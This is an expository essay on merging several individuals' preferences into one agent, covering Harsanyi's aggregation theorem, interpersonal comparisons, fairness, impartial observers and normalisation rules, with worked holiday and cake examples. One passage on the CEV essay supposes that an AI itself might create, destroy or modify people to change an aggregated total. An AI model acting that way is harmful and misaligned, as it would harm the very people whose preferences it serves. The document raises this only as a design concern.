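# Fairness between individuals when their preferences are merged into one agent

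## The task of merging preferences, and what fairness could mean in it

Preference aggregation is the problem of turning the preferences of several individuals into one set of preferences that a single decision-maker, called a merged agent, can act on. It arises when a family appoints a trustee, when citizens rely on one public authority, or when several artificial agents agree to hand their resources to a common successor. Most of the theory of preference aggregation belongs to welfare economics and to social choice theory, the study of rules for collective decisions.

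Much of the discussion goes back to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If a merged agent chooses consistently under risk and follows every preference that all the individuals share, it must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, in which each individual's utility is multiplied by a fixed number, the weight. People still disagree about whether such a sum can be fair to each individual, partly because "utility" and "fairness" each have more than one meaning.

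### Lotteries and utilities

Suppose Alice and Bob always travel together and want one agent to book their holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok or Cardiff. Flights sell out and bookings fall through, so the agent often has to choose between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability, such as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam.

Alice likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. That ranking does not show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff for her or barely better than Amsterdam. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed using lotteries to measure such differences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has a worked example with these three cities. Amsterdam gets the number 0 and Cardiff gets 1. Bangkok's number is the chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the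 alternative, that Alice would find exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok gets 0.75.

These numbers form her utility function. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The lottery just described has an expected utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75, the same as Bangkok. Alice prefers whichever of two lotteries has the higher expected utility. Suppose Bob ranks the cities in the opposite order, with Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 0.6 and Cardiff at 0.

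Not every set of preferences fits such numbers. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four conditions that together guarantee the fit. A person must be able to compare any two lotteries, must not prefer in circles, and must not let a small enough risk of something worse overturn a preference. The fourth condition, the independence axiom, matters most for fairness. It requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. For example, Alice prefers Cardiff (utility 1) to Bangkok (0.75). Suppose that either booking has a 50% chance of falling through, in which case she goes to Amsterdam (0). Her expected utilities drop to 0.5 for the Cardiff booking and 0.375 for the Bangkok one, so she still prefers Cardiff. Both bookings carry the same chance of Amsterdam, so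 under the axiom that chance cannot be a reason to switch.

### What unanimity settles

The Pareto condition requires the merged agent to follow any preference that Alice and Bob share. Mongin and Pivato split it into two parts in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. If everyone is indifferent between two options, the merged agent must be indifferent too. If at least one person prefers the first option and nobody prefers the second, the merged agent must prefer the first.

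The condition can rule out an option even when people have opposed tastes. Alice and Bob might consider tossing a coin between their favourites, Cardiff and Amsterdam. The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 for each of them, whereas Bangkok for certain is worth 0.75 to Alice and 0.6 to Bob. Both prefer Bangkok to the toss, so the merged agent must prefer it too.

Once no such improvement is left, Alice and Bob are on the Pareto frontier, the set of utility combinations at which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Here it runs from Amsterdam (0 for Alice, 1 for Bob) through Bangkok (0.75 and 0.6) to Cardiff (1 and 0), with lotteries between neighbouring destinations giving the points in between. The coin toss lies inside the frontier. Unanimity can get Alice and Bob to the frontier, but it can't settle which point on it to choose, because every move along it helps one and hurts the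 other, and questions of fairness begin with that choice.

### Why the numbers do not compare people

Adding up the utilities does not settle the matter, because the 0 and the 1 on Alice's scale were arbitrary. With the utilities above, Bangkok scores 1.35 and the other two cities score 1 each. But on Alice's scale, Amsterdam could just as well have been 1 and Cardiff 5, in which case Bangkok, three-quarters of the way up, would be 4. Each new number is the old one multiplied by four, plus one.

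Alice's preferences are the same on the new scale. If every utility is multiplied by a positive number *a* and increased by a constant *b*, the expected utility of every lottery is also multiplied by *a* and increased by *b*, since the probabilities add up to one. The lotteries therefore stay in the same order. Bangkok had an expected utility of 0.75 and the coin toss 0.5 on the old scale, and on the new one they have 4 and 3. But the sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities does change.

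| | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, first scale | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Alice, second scale | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Bob | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Sum using Alice's first scale | 1 | 1.35 | 1 |
| Sum using Alice's second scale | 2 | 4.6 | 5 |

Cardiff now wins, though neither person's preferences have changed. The multiplication changed the winner, since the added constant raises every total by the same amount. A weight of 1/4 on Alice's new utilities would cancel the multiplication. So "equal weights" has no meaning until someone has fixed a unit of utility for each person.

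The preferences themselves cannot fix the unit, as a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Two people may rank the three cities identically and agree about every lottery, so their utility functions are the same. Yet a trip to Cardiff may be a dream come true for one of them and only the least bad option for the other. Saying that one of them gains more from Cardiff requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that sets one person's gain or level of utility against another's. This judgement needs information that preferences over lotteries do not contain.

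Principles for merging preferences also differ in the kind of comparison they require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of level (is Alice at least as well off as Bob?) from comparisons of units (how large is Alice's gain relative to Bob's?). According to Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, adding up utilities requires comparing only gains and losses, while the maximin principle associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which puts the worst-off person first, requires comparing levels to identify that person.

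Many economists have held that no such comparison means anything. Lionel Robbins was the most influential of them, and Kenneth Arrow built the same assumption into the founding theorem of social choice theory. Harsanyi answered with the everyday example of someone with a spare concert ticket who wonders which friend would enjoy the evening most. Even a mistaken guess, he argued, means something. He allowed that the method may break down in hard cases, such as judging how much pleasure others really get from an esoteric kind of abstract art. His answer seems about right for friends and concerts, but it is less reassuring for a merged agent, which has to apply one exchange rate between Alice and Bob to every decision it makes.

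### Utility as preference and utility as wellbeing

Alice's 0.75 for Bangkok came from her choices between lotteries, and it could have more than one explanation. She might enjoy Bangkok almost as much as Cardiff. Or her enjoyment of Bangkok might be only halfway between Amsterdam and Cardiff, but she dislikes gambling so much that she needs a 75% chance of Cardiff to give up the certainty of Bangkok. Mongin and Pivato argue that the axioms justify treating these utilities as a record of preferences, including attitudes to risk, but that any conclusion about how intense a preference is or how well a life is going requires further assumptions.

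Authors differ over which of the two they mean. Greaves observes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Harsanyi and most commentators start from preferences. Greaves instead uses what is better or worse for a person, whether or not the person prefers it, as do Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, following the philosopher John Broome. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng means happiness, and hopes to compare it between people by counting the smallest increments that a person can notice.

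Harsanyi wanted the two readings to coincide. He acknowledged at the start of *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that the older idea of welfare as a plain sum of measurable satisfactions had collapsed under criticism from Vilfredo Pareto's followers, and he meant his theorem to give the sum a firmer basis. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that a sum of utilities derived from lotteries is not necessarily a sum of wellbeing. Greaves defends Harsanyi, arguing that talk of "amounts" of wellbeing had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to supply one, and that the dispute is largely about words.

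The distinction still matters for fairness, even if that settles who can call themselves a utilitarian, as an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk shows. Suppose that wellbeing can be measured independently, and compare an outcome in which two people have 5 units each with one in which one person has 10 and the other nothing. If utility equals wellbeing, both outcomes total 10. If utility is the square root of wellbeing, the equal outcome totals about 4.5 and the unequal one about 3.2, so the same rule of adding utilities now favours the equal outcome. Each person with square-root utility also prefers 5 units for certain to a coin toss between 10 and nothing. A sum of utilities can therefore penalise unequal wellbeing, but only to the extent that individuals' own utilities make them averse to risks with their wellbeing.

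It is clearest to use "utility" for the record of preferences and "wellbeing" for how good a life is.

### Three demands that go by the name of fairness

When Alice complains that the merged agent treats her unfairly, she may have any of three things in mind.

Alice may mean that she never had a proper chance. Ex ante fairness requires that people's chances or expectations, before chance settles the outcome, be equal or proportionate to some claim. For example, if Alice paid two-thirds of the travel fund, she might be due a two-thirds chance of getting her choice.

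She may mean that she has ended up with too little. Ex post fairness concerns what people have after chance has decided. Some of its defenders want outcomes to be equal. Others want to give priority to the worse off, so that a gain counts for more the less its recipient has. The two groups disagree about cases where the better-off person loses and nobody gains. Those who want equality see some improvement because the outcome is more equal, while those who favor priority see only a loss.

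Ex ante and ex post fairness can lead to opposite choices. Mongin and Pivato report an example by the legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico. In a version with Alice and Bob, whose utilities are assumed to be on a common scale, a steady plan gives Alice 3 and Bob 1 whatever happens. A coin plan gives 4 to the winner of a fair toss and 0 to the loser.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
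|---|---|---|---|
| Steady plan | Alice 3, Bob 1 | Alice 3, Bob 1 | Alice 3, Bob 1 |
| Coin plan | Alice 4, Bob 0 | Alice 0, Bob 4 | Alice 2, Bob 2 |

Only the coin plan gives people equal expectations. But however the coin lands, the gap between them is 4, compared with 2 under the steady plan, and the loser has less than Bob would have under the steady plan. Adler and Sanchirico judge equality by outcomes, and argue that policymakers should attend to "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects".

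Alice may also complain that she has been made worse off for Bob's benefit. A painful operation can be worth it because the patient who suffers is the one who later recovers. But one person's gain does not compensate another person for a loss, an idea known as the separateness of persons. This idea supports a limit on what the merged agent may take from one individual to benefit others.

Such a limit is different from a concern for equality. Suppose Alice has a utility of 6 and Bob has 2, and a policy would change this to 3 for Alice and 6 for Bob. The total rises from 8 to 9, the gap narrows from 4 to 3, and the lower utility rises from 2 to 3. Someone who cares about the total or about outcomes can approve of the policy. But Alice loses half of what she had, and may reasonably ask why Bob's gain should justify that. Her complaint presupposes a baseline for measuring losses. One candidate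 is the disagreement point, which is what each individual gets if they do not agree to merge.

The demands also differ in how much information they require. A coin toss between Alice's favourite option and Bob's gives each an equal chance of getting their way, whether or not their utilities can be compared. A cap that protects a fixed share of Alice's possible gains over the disagreement point can also be defined without comparing utilities, because changing the zero or unit of her scale doesn't change the ratio between two differences on it. But equal expectations and equal outcomes are meaningful only once Alice's and Bob's utilities are on a common scale.

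The two plans in the table show why it is difficult for one weighted sum to meet any of these demands. With equal weights the plans tie, because each plan's total is always 4, and neither the equal expectations of the coin plan nor the smaller gap of the steady plan makes any difference. A larger weight for Bob breaks the tie in favour of the coin plan, which someone who values equal chances would also prefer. But if the names are swapped, so that the steady plan gives Alice 1 and Bob 3, the same weights favour the steady plan. These weights favour whichever plan is better for Bob, whether or not the chances are equal.

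## Why consistency and unanimity lead to a weighted sum

If fixed weights don't account for equal chances or equal outcomes, Alice and Bob might want their merged agent to follow some other rule. Harsanyi's theorem shows that they would then have to give up either consistency under risk or respect for everything they agree on.

### What the theorem states

The theorem applies to a fixed group of individuals and a set of lotteries. It has three premises:

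- Each individual's preferences between the lotteries satisfy the conditions that guarantee a utility function, including the independence axiom.
- The merged agent's preferences satisfy the same conditions.
- If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the merged agent. This part of the Pareto condition is known as Pareto indifference.

Take any utility functions U₁, …, Uₙ that fit the individuals' preferences, and any V that fits the merged agent's. In the version of the theorem in Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, there are then numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every lottery p,

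V(p) = b + a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p).

Here Uᵢ(p) is the expected utility of p for individual i, and aᵢ is that individual's weight. The constant b shifts every lottery's value equally, so it doesn't affect any choice. The merged agent could reason without computing this sum, and as long as it met the premises, its choices would match those of an agent that did compute it.

### The proof

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that Harsanyi's own proof relied on an unstated assumption that any outcome for one person can occur together with any outcome for another. This assumption fails if, for example, Alice and Bob always travel together, because they can't end up in different places. Coulhon and Mongin (1989) called the original proof faulty and supplied a general one that does not need the assumption. The argument below does not need it either.

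If Alice gets equal expected utility from two lotteries, and Bob does too, both people are indifferent between them. By Pareto indifference, the merged agent must be indifferent too. The value of a lottery to the merged agent therefore depends only on the pair of expected utilities it gives Alice and Bob. For example, suppose a fourth city, Dublin, has a utility of 0.5 for each of them. A coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff also gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, so the merged agent must value Dublin and the coin toss equally.

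If a lottery leads to p with probability t and to q otherwise, Alice's expected utility is t times her utility for p plus (1 − t) times her utility for q. The same formula gives Bob's expected utility and, because the merged agent also maximises expected utility, V. So if we plot the pairs with Alice's utility on one axis and Bob's on the other, V changes at a constant rate along the straight line between any two attainable pairs.

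This is enough to produce the formula. On the graph, Amsterdam (0, 1), Bangkok (0.75, 0.6) and Cardiff (1, 0) are the corners of a triangle. Suppose the merged agent likes Bangkok best, at 1, and Amsterdam least, at 0, and finds Cardiff exactly as good as a 40% chance of Bangkok with Amsterdam as the alternative. Cardiff then has a value of 0.4. With a₁ as Alice's weight and a₂ as Bob's, the formula has to satisfy three equations:

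- Amsterdam: b + a₂ = 0
- Bangkok: b + 0.75a₁ + 0.6a₂ = 1
- Cardiff: b + a₁ = 0.4

The only solution is a₁ = 2.4, a₂ = 2 and b = −2. Every lottery over the three cities is a mixture of the corners, and both V and the formula assign a mixture of lotteries the corresponding mixture of their values, so they agree over the whole triangle. Dublin, for example, has the value −2 + 1.2 + 1 = 0.2, halfway between the values of Amsterdam and Cardiff, as the coin toss requires.

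The formula also holds for a destination outside the triangle. Mixing a small enough chance of that destination with a lottery from the middle of the triangle gives a lottery inside the triangle, where the formula already holds. The values of the mixture and the middle lottery then determine the value of the new destination, which must be the one the formula gives. With more people, the same argument works in more dimensions.

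Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a version of the argument that shows more directly why the values add, for cases where outcomes can be freely combined. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and neither likes coconuts. One coin-flip lottery gives both their favourite fruit on heads and gives both a coconut on tails. Another gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut on heads, and gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry on tails. Each person has a 50% chance of their favourite fruit in either lottery, so the merged agent must be indifferent between the two. If the outcome where both get coconuts has value zero, then half the value of pleasing both equals half the value of pleasing only Ann plus half the value of pleasing only Bob. Doubling both sides shows that the value of pleasing both is the value of pleasing only Ann plus the value of pleasing only Bob.

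An egalitarian may well object to this step, because one lottery always treats Ann and Bob alike, while the other always leaves only one of them with a coconut. A merged agent that gave extra weight to equal outcomes would prefer the first lottery.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online essay about an AI that would act on humanity's combined preferences, points out that such extra credit can make the agent choose an option everyone likes less. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to base those preferences on what people would want if they were better informed.) Suppose Dublin were worth only 0.49 to both Alice and Bob. Both would prefer the coin toss, at 0.5, but an agent that gave enough extra credit for equality would still send them to Dublin. The essay treats this as decisive. It seems less decisive given that Alice and Bob agree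 on the toss only while neither knows who will lose. The loser gets 0 and would by then much rather have gone to Dublin.

### Which Pareto condition makes the weights positive

Pareto indifference does not make the merged agent benevolent. A spiteful agent that tried to minimize the sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities would satisfy it, with negative weights for both. Harsanyi acknowledged in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that ruling out negative weights requires a further postulate.

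*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin 1994) shows what each condition implies about the weights. If the merged agent must find one lottery at least as good as another whenever everyone does, no weight is negative. Under Strong Pareto, one person's preference decides when everyone else is indifferent, so every weight is positive.

In the example, Bob gets 0.6 from both Bangkok and a lottery with a 60% chance of Amsterdam and a 40% chance of Cardiff, while Alice gets 0.75 from Bangkok and 0.4 from the lottery. Strong Pareto therefore requires the merged agent to prefer Bangkok. The merged agent's value for Bangkok exceeds its value for the lottery by 0.35 times Alice's weight, so her weight must be positive.

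The essay on CEV starts from the seemingly weaker condition that if everyone strictly prefers one option, the merged agent must too. It shows that this implies Pareto indifference, provided there are two options, C and D, such that everyone prefers C to D. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B. Mix A with a tiny chance of C, and B with the same chance of D. Everyone now prefers the mixture with A, so the merged agent must prefer it too, however tiny the chance. The merged agent therefore cannot prefer B to A, because a small enough chance of C or D would not reverse that preference. Swapping A and B shows that it cannot prefer A to B either. But this form of unanimity allows Bob's weight to be zero, since an agent that simply obeyed Alice would never go against a preference that she and Bob shared.

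### Weights on the Pareto frontier

Weighted sums also turn up for a geometric reason. Since the merged agent can use lotteries, any point on a straight line between two attainable utility pairs is attainable too, so the frontier has no dents. Nothing attainable lies above and to the right of a point on it. One can therefore lay a ruler through the point so that every attainable pair is on the ruler or below it. The slope of the ruler corresponds to a pair of weights, and with those weights no attainable pair has a higher weighted sum than the chosen point. (At the very end of a curved frontier, one of the weights may have to be zero.)

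In the example, Bangkok has the highest weighted sum when the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is between 8:15 and 12:5. Amsterdam has the highest sum at lower ratios, and Cardiff does at higher ones.

Someone can pick a point on the frontier without using a weighted sum. Suppose Alice and Bob treat their scales as comparable and want their expected utilities to be equal and as high as possible. They would choose a lottery with about an 87% chance of Bangkok and a 13% chance of Amsterdam, which is worth about 0.65 to each. With weights of 8 for Alice and 15 for Bob, no option has a higher weighted sum than this lottery, but Amsterdam, Bangkok and every other lottery between them tie with it at 15. An agent that used only these weights could just as well choose Amsterdam, which gives Alice a utility of 0.

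A weighted sum in Harsanyi's sense uses the same weights for every set of options, whereas a rule of equal expected utilities produces new weights each time the options change. If Bangkok and Dublin drop out, the equality rule leads to a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff, and the weights that fit that coin toss are equal. An agent that kept the weights of 8 and 15 would choose Amsterdam for certain.

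Commenters on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* disagreed about how to interpret straight stretches of the frontier. One imagined an agent that wants the universe turned into paperclips and another that wants staples, each with a 30% chance of winning a fight. Both would gain from a 50% chance of getting their way, but no agent that satisfies the axioms can prefer that even lottery to both of the certain outcomes. Another commenter proposed tossing the coin first and then building a consistent agent for the winner, which gives both sides the expected utilities they agreed on. The first commenter objected that the resulting agent would not embody their joint preferences. That seems right, since the fairness comes entirely from the coin toss.

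### Equal weights from an impartial observer

A weight of one in a million for Bob would satisfy every premise of the aggregation theorem. Harsanyi had a separate argument for giving everyone the same weight, which he first sketched in 1953. Mongin and Pivato introduce it with the example of a poor person who proposes an income distribution that heavily favours the poor. Nobody else can tell whether this person is being impartial. The suspicion of bias would disappear if the person did not know which position they would occupy.

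Harsanyi imagined an observer with an equal chance of being any member of the group, who would take on that member's tastes as well as their circumstances. The observer satisfies the conditions of expected utility theory and, when imagining being a given member, must rank lotteries as that member does. This second requirement is called the principle of acceptance. The value of an option is then the average of the observer's utilities for being each member. If the group's size is fixed, ranking options by this average gives the same order as ranking them by the sum.

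The observer still has to fit Alice's and Bob's utilities onto one scale. Suppose the observer rates being Alice in Amsterdam at 0.2 and being Alice in Cardiff at 1, and rates being Bob in Cardiff at 0.2 and being Bob in Amsterdam at 0.4. Bangkok is three-quarters of the way up Alice's range and six-tenths of the way up Bob's, so the principle of acceptance requires the observer to rate being Alice there at 0.8 and being Bob there at 0.32.

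| | Being Alice | Being Bob | Average | Worse position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Bangkok | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

This observer chooses Cardiff. On the original scales, which both ran from 0 to 1, Alice has four times Bob's weight because the observer believes she has four times as much at stake. An observer who thought they had equal stakes would choose Bangkok. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes a passage in which Harsanyi wrote that the average follows without any additional ethical postulates. That is true of the arithmetic, but the weights are equal only on the observer's own scale, and two observers may use different scales.

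Rawls also asked what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", where they did not know who they were, but he rejected Harsanyi's way of answering that question. Mongin and Pivato distinguish several objections in Rawls's work.

One objection is that not knowing who you are is different from having an equal chance of being anyone. Harsanyi's step relies on a principle, associated with Pierre-Simon Laplace, of assigning equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any possibility. A standard difficulty is that these probabilities depend on how one lists the possibilities. In a group of one employer and nine workers, the chance of being the employer is one in ten if one lists people, and one in two if one lists social positions. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Rawls's own observers take the place of representatives of social classes rather than of individuals.

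Rawls also denied that people in this position should maximise expected utility, and argued for the maximin rule instead. In the table, this rule selects Bangkok, where the worse position is 0.32. He also doubted that an observer who had given up all their own preferences would still be a particular person making a judgement. Mongin and Pivato add that such an observer may not be able to take on someone else's preferences fully. For example, Alice can imagine only some of what Cleopatra or Shakespeare cared about.

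The objection to equal probabilities seems right if the probabilities are supposed to follow from ignorance. Someone could instead stipulate them to express the belief that everyone matters equally. Rawls's complaint about probability would then be much weaker, but the argument would assume the equality it was meant to establish. Mongin and Pivato think this defeats the purpose of the construction. They also consider letting each observer assign whatever probabilities seem reasonable to them, which gives as many sets of weights as there are observers.

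### Whether the sum measures wellbeing

Fleurbaey and Mongin find two complaints in Sen and Weymark's objection that the sum need not be a sum of wellbeing. Sen called the result "primarily a representation theorem", meaning it shows how to write preferences down but has little bearing on ethics.

Weymark objects that even the addition depends on how the preferences are represented as numbers. Suppose we replace Alice's expected utility for every lottery with its square. Bangkok goes from 0.75 to 0.5625 and a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff goes from 0.5 to 0.25, but her ranking of the lotteries stays the same. To get the merged agent's value, we must now take the square root of Alice's number before multiplying it by her weight. The formula is therefore no longer a weighted sum of the numbers, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

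Neither complaint affects what the merged agent chooses. Mongin and Pivato also point out that, under any such rewriting of the sum, the trade-offs between Alice and Bob still do not depend on how well a third person is doing. But the complaints undermine the claim that the merged agent maximises total wellbeing.

Fleurbaey and Mongin reply to both by starting from an independent measure of wellbeing. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by adding up everyone's wellbeing. They assume that each person prefers outcomes that give them more wellbeing, and that people's interests vary enough. Their key assumption is that the utilitarian's ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying the expected utility conditions and Pareto indifference.

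By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking must follow a weighted sum of the utilities people reveal in their choices between lotteries, but for outcomes without risk it must also follow the plain sum of wellbeing. The utilitarian is indifferent between 5 units for each of two people and 10 for either of them alone. With the square-root utilities discussed earlier, no pair of weights makes the weighted sum equal in all three cases. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that both requirements can hold only if each person's utility rises in a straight line with their wellbeing. Any merged agent that meets Harsanyi's premises therefore maximises a weighted sum of wellbeing.

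The argument depends mostly on the key assumption, because it rules out people who are cautious about their own wellbeing, such as those with square-root utilities. Someone who thinks such caution is reasonable can reject the assumption. Fleurbaey and Mongin say they aim to answer Sen's criticism rather than to justify utilitarianism itself.

Greaves, by contrast, does without an independent measure of wellbeing. Before decision theory, she argues, talking about amounts of wellbeing was like asking whether one cubic package is "twice as big" as another. Ordinary usage settles which package is bigger, but not whether "twice" refers to width, the area of a face or volume. Harsanyi settled the matter for wellbeing by using the utility scale, much as a mover could decide to measure packages by width. On this view, the symbols that Fleurbaey and Mongin add for true wellbeing have no definite meaning.

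Greaves's reply seems the stronger defence of Harsanyi's terminology, since it does not require everyone to have the same attitude to risk. But it also makes his conclusion less ambitious, because if wellbeing is defined as whatever makes the sum correct, the sum can't be used to persuade someone who measures wellbeing differently. On either reply, the weights may be unequal, as Greaves, Fleurbaey and Mongin all accept.

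### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes, without argument, that the independence axiom applies to the merged agent. Mongin observes that decision theorists have not taken the axiom for granted, even for individuals, since the economist Maurice Allais criticised it in the 1950s. Applying it to a group raises a further doubt. When Alice chooses between two bookings that carry the same risk of ending in Amsterdam, she can disregard that risk. For a group, a risk common to both options may affect how evenly the members' chances are spread, and the economist Peter Diamond based a well-known objection on this. Unanimity is also questionable when people agree on a lottery only because they have different beliefs about its probabilities.

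The theorem also doesn't settle who belongs to the group. It applies equally well to Alice and Bob alone or to a group that includes everyone living near their hotel, and anyone left out has no claim on the merged agent. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences, partly because otherwise people, and possibly the AI itself, would have an incentive to create, destroy or modify others to change the total.

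The largest gap is in the weights, which the preferences don't always determine. Suppose a third traveller, Carol, has a utility for every outcome equal to Alice's plus Bob's. A merged agent that gives each of the three a weight of 1 makes the same choices as one that gives Alice 3, Bob 3 and Carol −1. In such a case, we can't tell from the formula alone whether the merged agent is treating Carol well.

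One way to get equal weights is to add a principle of impartiality. Under Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version, two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of wellbeing. If Alice and Bob swap levels, the sum must stay the same, so moving from one level to the other must change Alice's utility by the same amount as Bob's. This requires them to have the same attitude to risks with their wellbeing, an assumption that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk themselves call incredible. If Alice is more cautious than Bob, the premises contradict each other.

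Sen also objected that the theorem covers only one set of preferences at a time. If Alice changed her mind about Bangkok, her weight could change completely without violating any premise. Mongin therefore considers rules that specify in advance what the merged agent should prefer for every possible combination of utility functions. He requires the ranking of two options to depend only on people's utilities for those two. The weights then have to stay the same whatever people's utilities are, and a further condition can require them to be equal.

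But the rule also has to compare people's utilities. Mongin proves that if changing the zero or unit of someone's utilities must not affect the results, the only rules that satisfy Strong Pareto are dictatorships, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail. This is because when Alice and Bob disagree and both have positive weights, stretching Alice's scale far enough can change the winner, as happened when Cardiff overtook Bangkok.

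## Choosing whose interests count for how much: weights and bargaining solutions

Mongin's result about dictatorships applies to rules that rank options two at a time and ignore the zeros and units of people's scales. A merged agent can avoid it by using people's best and worst options to put their utilities on a common scale, and then adding them up. Or it can use a bargaining rule, which picks a point on the Pareto frontier by comparing what people could gain from an agreement with what they would have without one.

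Suppose Alice and Bob can divide a cake, but neither gets any unless they agree. If Alice gets a share x, her utility is x and Bob's is √(1 − x). Half the cake is worth 0.5 to Alice and about 0.71 to Bob, so Bob would rather have half for certain than a 70% chance of all of it.

The unweighted sum of their utilities is highest when Alice gets three-quarters of the cake, because giving her more would lower Bob's utility by more than it raised hers. Doubling all of Bob's utilities doesn't change his preferences, but the sum is then highest when he gets the whole cake.

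The doubling has the opposite effect under a rule that equalises their utilities. On the original scales, this rule gives Alice about 0.618 of the cake, and each of them gets a utility of about 0.618. After the doubling, her share rises to about 0.828, because Bob now needs less cake to match her utility.

Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, illustrates the extremes with two Sesame Street characters. Both are "utility monsters", philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a being that gains so much from resources that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Cookie Monster gets enormous utility from each cookie, so maximising the sum of utilities means spending almost everything on cookies. Oscar the Grouch gets almost no utility from anything, so a rule that prioritises whoever has the lowest utility has to spend almost everything on him. Because the units of utility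 are arbitrary, rescaling someone's utilities can turn them into either monster without changing their preferences.

### Putting utilities on a common scale

The simplest remedy is range normalisation, which sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1. Economists call the rule that maximises the sum of these utilities relative utilitarianism. It gives Alice 0.75 of the cake whatever scale Bob's utilities started on, because normalising undoes any rescaling.

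Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived this rule from axioms in 1999. Arrow had required that a choice among the available options depend only on preferences about those options. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024), Dhillon and Mertens relaxed this requirement so that it covers only redundant options. An option is redundant if some lottery over the remaining options is just as good as that option for every individual.

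In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) instead start from Harsanyi's premises and add one about conflicts between two people. They measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another by the difference between the options' values on that person's 0-to-1 scale. Under the added premise, if Alice prefers one option exactly as strongly as Bob prefers the other, and everyone else is indifferent, the merged agent must be indifferent too. In the holiday example, Alice prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam by 1 and Bob prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff by 1, so the merged agent must value the two cities equally. Cardiff contributes only Alice's weight to the sum and Amsterdam only Bob's, so the two weights must be equal.

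This argument derives equal weights from a measure of preference strength, and Karni and Weymark acknowledge that using the measure to compare people is a normative judgement. The comparison treats everyone as having the same capacity for wellbeing, even if they don't. They cite Robbins, the critic of interpersonal comparisons, who thought only an ethical principle could justify assuming equal capacities. That assumption seems a reasonable starting point for a merged agent that knows nothing else about the people involved, but it ignores any evidence that a trip would mean far more to one person than to the other.

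Range normalisation also requires a decision about which options set the range. Peitler and Schlag discuss an example by the economist David Pearce about five kindergarten children. Under one policy, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. If only these two policies set each child's range, the first scores 1 for each of the four children and wins by 4 to 1. If the ranges also cover outcomes in which any of those four children dies, a single toy is a tiny fraction of each one's range, and the second policy wins.

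Peitler and Schlag derive both versions from axioms. They recommend using only the available options in bargaining, where people want a fair share of what they can achieve. For public policy, they recommend using all possible options so that successive decisions are consistent. They warn that a planner who could tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice. But when the scale covers all possible options, someone with one extreme fear will have a very low worst outcome, so everything else in that person's life takes up a small part of the scale and counts for little in ordinary decisions.

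An option that nobody would choose can also change the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019), where they study how someone torn between moral theories should act and treat the theories like individuals with conflicting preferences. In the example, Abdullah gives out grants and is unsure whether all sentient animals matter morally or only humans do. He has three serious applications and a fourth for migraine research that would inject rats with randomly selected chemicals. The last two columns of the table give the range-normalised sums if he weights both views equally.

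| Application | All-species view | Humans-only view | Sum without the rat research | Sum with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1.86 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Disease control | 15 | 9 | 1.4 | 1.83 |
| Rat research | −50 | 0 | – | 0 |

The rat research widens the range of the all-species view from 10 points to 70, so the differences between the serious applications shrink on that view, and cash then beats disease control. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest setting the scales using only the options on the Pareto frontier, which would remove the problem here.

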